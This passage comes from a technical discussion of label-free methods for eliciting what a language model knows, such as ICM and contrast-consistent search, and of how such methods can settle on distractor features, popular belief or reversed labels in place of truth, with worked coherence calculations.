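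Convincing evidence of new ability would therefore have to show a change in the steps themselves. The trained model would regularly take a step that the base model almost never takes, even when the base model's prompt contains all the earlier steps. The training could not use correct answers, a teacher or an outside checker, and the problems would have to be newer than the pretraining data. None of the label-free experiments described here reports such a test.

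## What happens when the most coherent labelling is not the true one?

Many sets of labels can be coherent, but at most one is correct. Wen and colleagues built a task to show how this limits ICM. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, then kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did no better than chance.

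Labels that score no better than chance may still have followed a consistent standard, such as vivid imagery. If vivid poems mention the sun no more often than dull ones, labels that follow this standard perfectly will match the researchers' choices only half the time. Without the answer key, nobody could tell these labels from the intended ones by how well they fit together.

Wen and colleagues deliberately chose an arbitrary preference. Truth should be easier to find, because a prompt can name it and pretraining text contains a lot about it. But any other concept that could organise the same items is still a possible basis for the labels, so the method might find one of those instead.

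### Other features that pass the consistency test

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search on the premise that few features in a language model other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Take any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, and a probe with

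p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

If h is 1, the two terms of the loss are [1 − (1 − 0)]² and min{1, 0}². If h is 0, they are [0 − (1 − 1)]² and min{0, 1}². All four terms are zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's predictions match h exactly. For 2,560 questions, 2^2560 rules achieve this, including the correct answers, their exact opposites and any answers chosen by coin toss.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so another theorem covers intermediate values. It shows that, with a symmetrical version of the loss, reversing any probe's outputs on a chosen set of questions doesn't change the loss. The probe can therefore be changed to give any set of answers with the same loss.

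The theorems show that such probes exist, not that training produces them. A real probe is a simple function of the model's activations and can express only some of these rules. The rule it learns depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

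In a more natural version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The label-free probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so treating her opinion as the answer was defensible. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may only have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word Alice used. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained information about the sentiment.

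Contrast-consistent search also agreed closely with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. PCA ignores negation, so the consistency requirement may contribute little to the probes' accuracy.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the solution to this problem. It excludes most of the 2^2560 rules, because they assign labels as arbitrarily as coin tosses and a model cannot predict one toss from the others. But it does not exclude rules based on prominent features. A model could learn the Banana rule from a few examples and then predict the other labels almost perfectly, so labels that follow the added word could easily score higher than labels that follow the sentiment.

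Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They attribute to Burns the reply that there are only a few such features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short.

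### How more data can favour the wrong concept

The amount of unlabelled data also affects which concept the most coherent labelling follows. In this invented example, a model could explain true-or-false labels with either of two concepts. Concept A, the intended one, has a prior probability of 1/8. The model predicts each label that follows it with probability 0.9, because some claims are hard to judge. Concept B is irrelevant but easy to apply, such as whether a claim contains more than 12 words. Its prior probability is only 2⁻²⁰, but the model predicts each label that follows it with probability 0.99.

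Choosing concept A takes 3 bits, and each label then takes about 0.152 bits. Choosing B takes 20 bits, and each label then takes about 0.0145 bits.

| Items | Coherence of labels that follow A | Coherence of labels that follow B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6.0 | −20.3 |
| 100 | −18.2 | −21.4 |
| 124 | −21.85 | −21.80 |
| 2,560 | −392.1 | −57.1 |

The intended labels are more coherent for up to 123 items, but the irrelevant labels are more coherent for 124 or more because the 17 extra bits for choosing B count only once, regardless of the number of items.

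In an earlier example, constant labels scored highest on large datasets for the same reason, but the usual safeguards against constant labels don't remove B. A term that rewards an even split has no effect if about half of the claims have more than 12 words. Consistency rules can fail too. "Response A is longer than response B" contradicts "Response B is longer than response A", so labels based on length satisfy ICM's rule for comparisons.

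Correct labels would prevent this. A label that fits A but not B is 0.9/0.01 = 90 times as likely under A, so every such label is strong evidence for the intended concept. A label-free search has no such evidence because it chooses the labels as well as the concept.

Mutual predictability leaves out nearly all of the penalty for choosing a concept, so it favours B much sooner. With 20 items, the labels that follow A score about −3.0 and those that follow B score about −0.3.

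ICM may still find A because its search is imperfect. It labels items gradually, and A's higher prior makes the early labels likely to follow A. Switching to B would then mean changing many labels, and the first few changes would lower the score. A more thorough search could reach labels that are more coherent but less accurate.

### Reversed labels

Reversing every label in a coherent set gives another coherent set. Researchers who use contrast-consistent search, including Wen and colleagues in their comparison with ICM, report the accuracy of whichever of the two labellings is more accurate. Choosing between them requires one bit of information, but a probe that is 71% accurate with one labelling is 29% accurate with the other. For that probe, five randomly chosen items with known answers would identify the better labelling about 85% of the time.

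With ICM, the words "True" and "False" favour one reading. Suppose that, in the invented example, the reverse of concept A has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ and is equally easy to apply. The intended labels are then 7 bits more coherent than their reverse, however many items there are. This differs from the case of concept B, whose labels win when there are enough data.

Labels can also be reversed on only part of a dataset. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt's worked examples had Alice identify the topics of short texts correctly, but always give wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answers for companies, while performing well on other topics. Other label-free methods mostly gave correct answers. Choosing whether to reverse all of an affected probe's answers would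 not have fixed it, because reversing them would have corrected the answers about companies but made most of the others wrong.

### Stress tests with competing features

The distractions in these experiments were artificial. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests more realistic ones. It uses bootstrapping in place of ICM, along with probes and other kinds of prompting, but no finetuning, so its results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

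In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers picked one solution at random and added a distracting feature. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

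A professor's opinion is normally good evidence, so following it is not an obvious mistake. Here the professor was right only half the time, which the model could not know from a single prompt. Comparing many problems could in principle reveal this, but only if the model recognised enough of the correct solutions without relying on the professor's opinion.

LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the version used here, a statement's political leaning was unrelated to its accuracy. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as they should. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true for every method except ensembles of PCA probes. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to check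 many of these statements, but that alone would not make its labels follow political leaning.

Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. That exception is mildly encouraging for ICM, which is closely related to bootstrapping.

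The prompts in both tests stated the intended concept in plain words. The prompt in the sun-poem task did not state the concept, so that failure could have been due to wording. The LIAR result shows that the method can fail even when the wording is clear.

### Unbalanced training sets

When all the training items belong to one class, the correct labelling gives every item the same label. A method that avoids such labellings then has to divide the items by some other feature.

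This may be why label-free methods did poorly in the computer-command test described earlier. Each item was a sequence of ten commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini as it did an ordinary task. In some items, it also tried to download and run a dummy malware file. The probe trained on an easier labelled task did well with Llama 3.1 70B but scored only 0.67 with the 8B model. Contrast-consistent search scored 0.75 with the 8B model and a balanced training set.

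The dataset also contained an unintended clue. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, while GPT-4o mini had written every command in the malicious ones. A method could therefore score above chance by detecting which model wrote the commands, without recognising an attack.

The effect of imbalance can be hard to predict. The researchers call it surprising that contrast-consistent search did so well on GSM8K when every training solution was wrong. Labelling a wrong solution "True" always makes a false statement and labelling it "False" always makes a true one, so subtracting the average activation for each word should also remove information about truth.

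### Questions with no correct answer

Some questions have no correct answer, but a label-free method can still find a coherent set of labels for them. For example, labelling every left-wing claim True and every right-wing claim False is consistent and easy to predict, although it doesn't make the claims true or false.

To test this, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and value judgments scores in between. The researchers measured

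relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(G and P mixed equally)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and P the set for politics. A value near 1 means that the political scores cluster around the middle of the mathematics scores. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the value is 0.5.

With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well, scoring above 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. But relative confidence was below 60% for every method that did not use the correct labels. If the two sets of scores have the same average, 60% means that the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. The methods' scores were therefore almost as confident for value judgments as for arithmetic.

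The two kinds of item look very different, which makes the test somewhat unrealistic. Contrast-consistent search mainly separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false.

### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

The researchers tried two remedies. They trained probes on an easy task with known answers (judging which of two numbers is larger), hoping the probes would also work on harder tasks. They also combined up to 256 probes, in case some tracked truth when the most prominent one did not.

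They combined the probes in two ways. Consensus weighting counts a new probe's votes as they are if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the items, and reverses them otherwise. This stops opposite readings of the same feature from cancelling out, but it doesn't help if most of the probes track the wrong feature. The second method gives more weight to probes that perform better on the easy task. A probe scoring 0.8 gets about 20 times the weight of one scoring 0.5.

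The researchers also trained probes on the easy labels and the unlabelled target task together. Some of these methods resisted certain distractions better, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but none worked reliably across all the tests. Normalising clusters of activations separately, a published technique for reducing the effect of distracting features, did not noticeably help with the professor's opinions.

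Easy labels can rule out a concept only if the concept gives wrong answers on the easy task. If the task is comparing numbers, the easy labels would rule out labelling by political leaning but not labelling by what most people believe, because people know which of two numbers is larger.

### Does pretraining make falsehoods costly?

Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining penalises most coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, because they conflict with much other text. They expect stronger reasoning models to do better by noticing contradictions that are not obvious from the text.

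The argument is plausible for conspiracy theories, which contradict many ordinary facts. Suppose people state a falsehood four times as often as the corresponding truth. On its own, the falsehood takes 2 fewer bits to encode. If the dataset also has three questions whose well-known answers contradict the falsehood, and each contradiction adds 1 bit, the falsehood takes 1 bit more than the truth. With only one such question, it still takes 1 bit less. The argument therefore depends on whether the model connects the falsehood with facts that contradict it, and on whether those facts appear among the questions or strongly influence the model's predictions.

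Qiu and colleagues give the moral defence of slavery as a historical case, and say that its conflict with new observations, such as the idea of universal human rights, exposed it. But a search over labels gets no new observations and can use only what the model learned in pretraining, so an error that nobody has yet noticed may conflict with very little of that.

A concept such as "what most people believe" is harder still to rule out. It agrees with truth on most questions, and a model trained on human text is likely to represent it. Suppose the model gives this concept and truth the same prior, but assigns each label a probability of 0.95 when the labels follow popular belief and 0.90 when they follow truth. Over 2,560 items, the popular labels are about 200 bits more coherent. If most people are right about 90% of the items, these labels would score 90% on a benchmark, which would look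 like a success. But all the mistakes would be ones that people share, and correcting such mistakes is a main reason to train without human labels.

ICM's result on TruthfulQA is evidence against this possibility. The benchmark tests popular misconceptions, so labels that followed popular belief should have scored badly, but ICM's model scored about 91%. This evidence is weaker because the consistency rule leaked information about the answers. The misconceptions are also widely known to be false, so the pretraining text probably contains many corrections, which makes TruthfulQA a poor test of errors that nobody has corrected in writing. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that label-free methods may fail when consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

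Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes on TruthfulQA were sensitive to the prompt. With Chinchilla, the probes were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to read questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it attributed the answers to an imaginary professor. They argue that the probes should not need such instructions if they detect the model's knowledge. The prompt's effect was less consistent in other models.

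Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false if the correct answers take more bits to describe than an average set drawn from the prior.

### Too much coherence

Qiu and colleagues think a search can go too far even with a good prior. After many rounds of Gibbs sampling, responses sometimes became unnatural to human readers while still scoring highly on automated benchmarks. They suggest the cause may be a limitation of in-context learning or too much optimisation.

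One possible cause is a small mismatch between the prior and what the researchers want. Qiu and colleagues argue that such a mismatch has only a modest effect on accuracy, because their accuracy guarantee changes smoothly with the prior, but that it could make responses completely unreadable. Even so, the most coherent labels can change abruptly. In the two-concept example with 124 items, raising the prior of A from 12.5% to 13% makes A's labels the most coherent again. If B is unrelated to the correct answers, that change raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

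Another possible cause is having too many questions on a narrow subject. In the two-concept example, B wins only when there are enough items, so adding questions can reduce accuracy. More pretraining data on the subject would help if it made the model surer about which claims are true, because each label that follows A would then take fewer bits.

Qiu and colleagues recommend using fewer questions, stopping the search early or lowering β, which makes the sampler favour coherent labels less strongly. The effect of β is easy to calculate in the example. Allowing for labels that occasionally depart from a concept, the total weight of the sets associated with A is

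(1/8)^β · (0.9^β + 0.1^β)^n

where n is the number of items. For B, the prior is 2⁻²⁰ and the label probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The table shows how many items it takes for B to outweigh A.

| β | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | B never outweighs A |
| 1.1 | About 500 |
| 1.5 | About 160 |
| 2 | About 130 |
| No upper limit | 124 |

At β = 1, the sampler draws A about 131,000 times as often as B, however many items there are. At β = 2, most of this protection against drawing B is gone. Lowering β therefore helps mainly when it brings β close to 1, where the sampler does little more than draw sets of answers from the prior.
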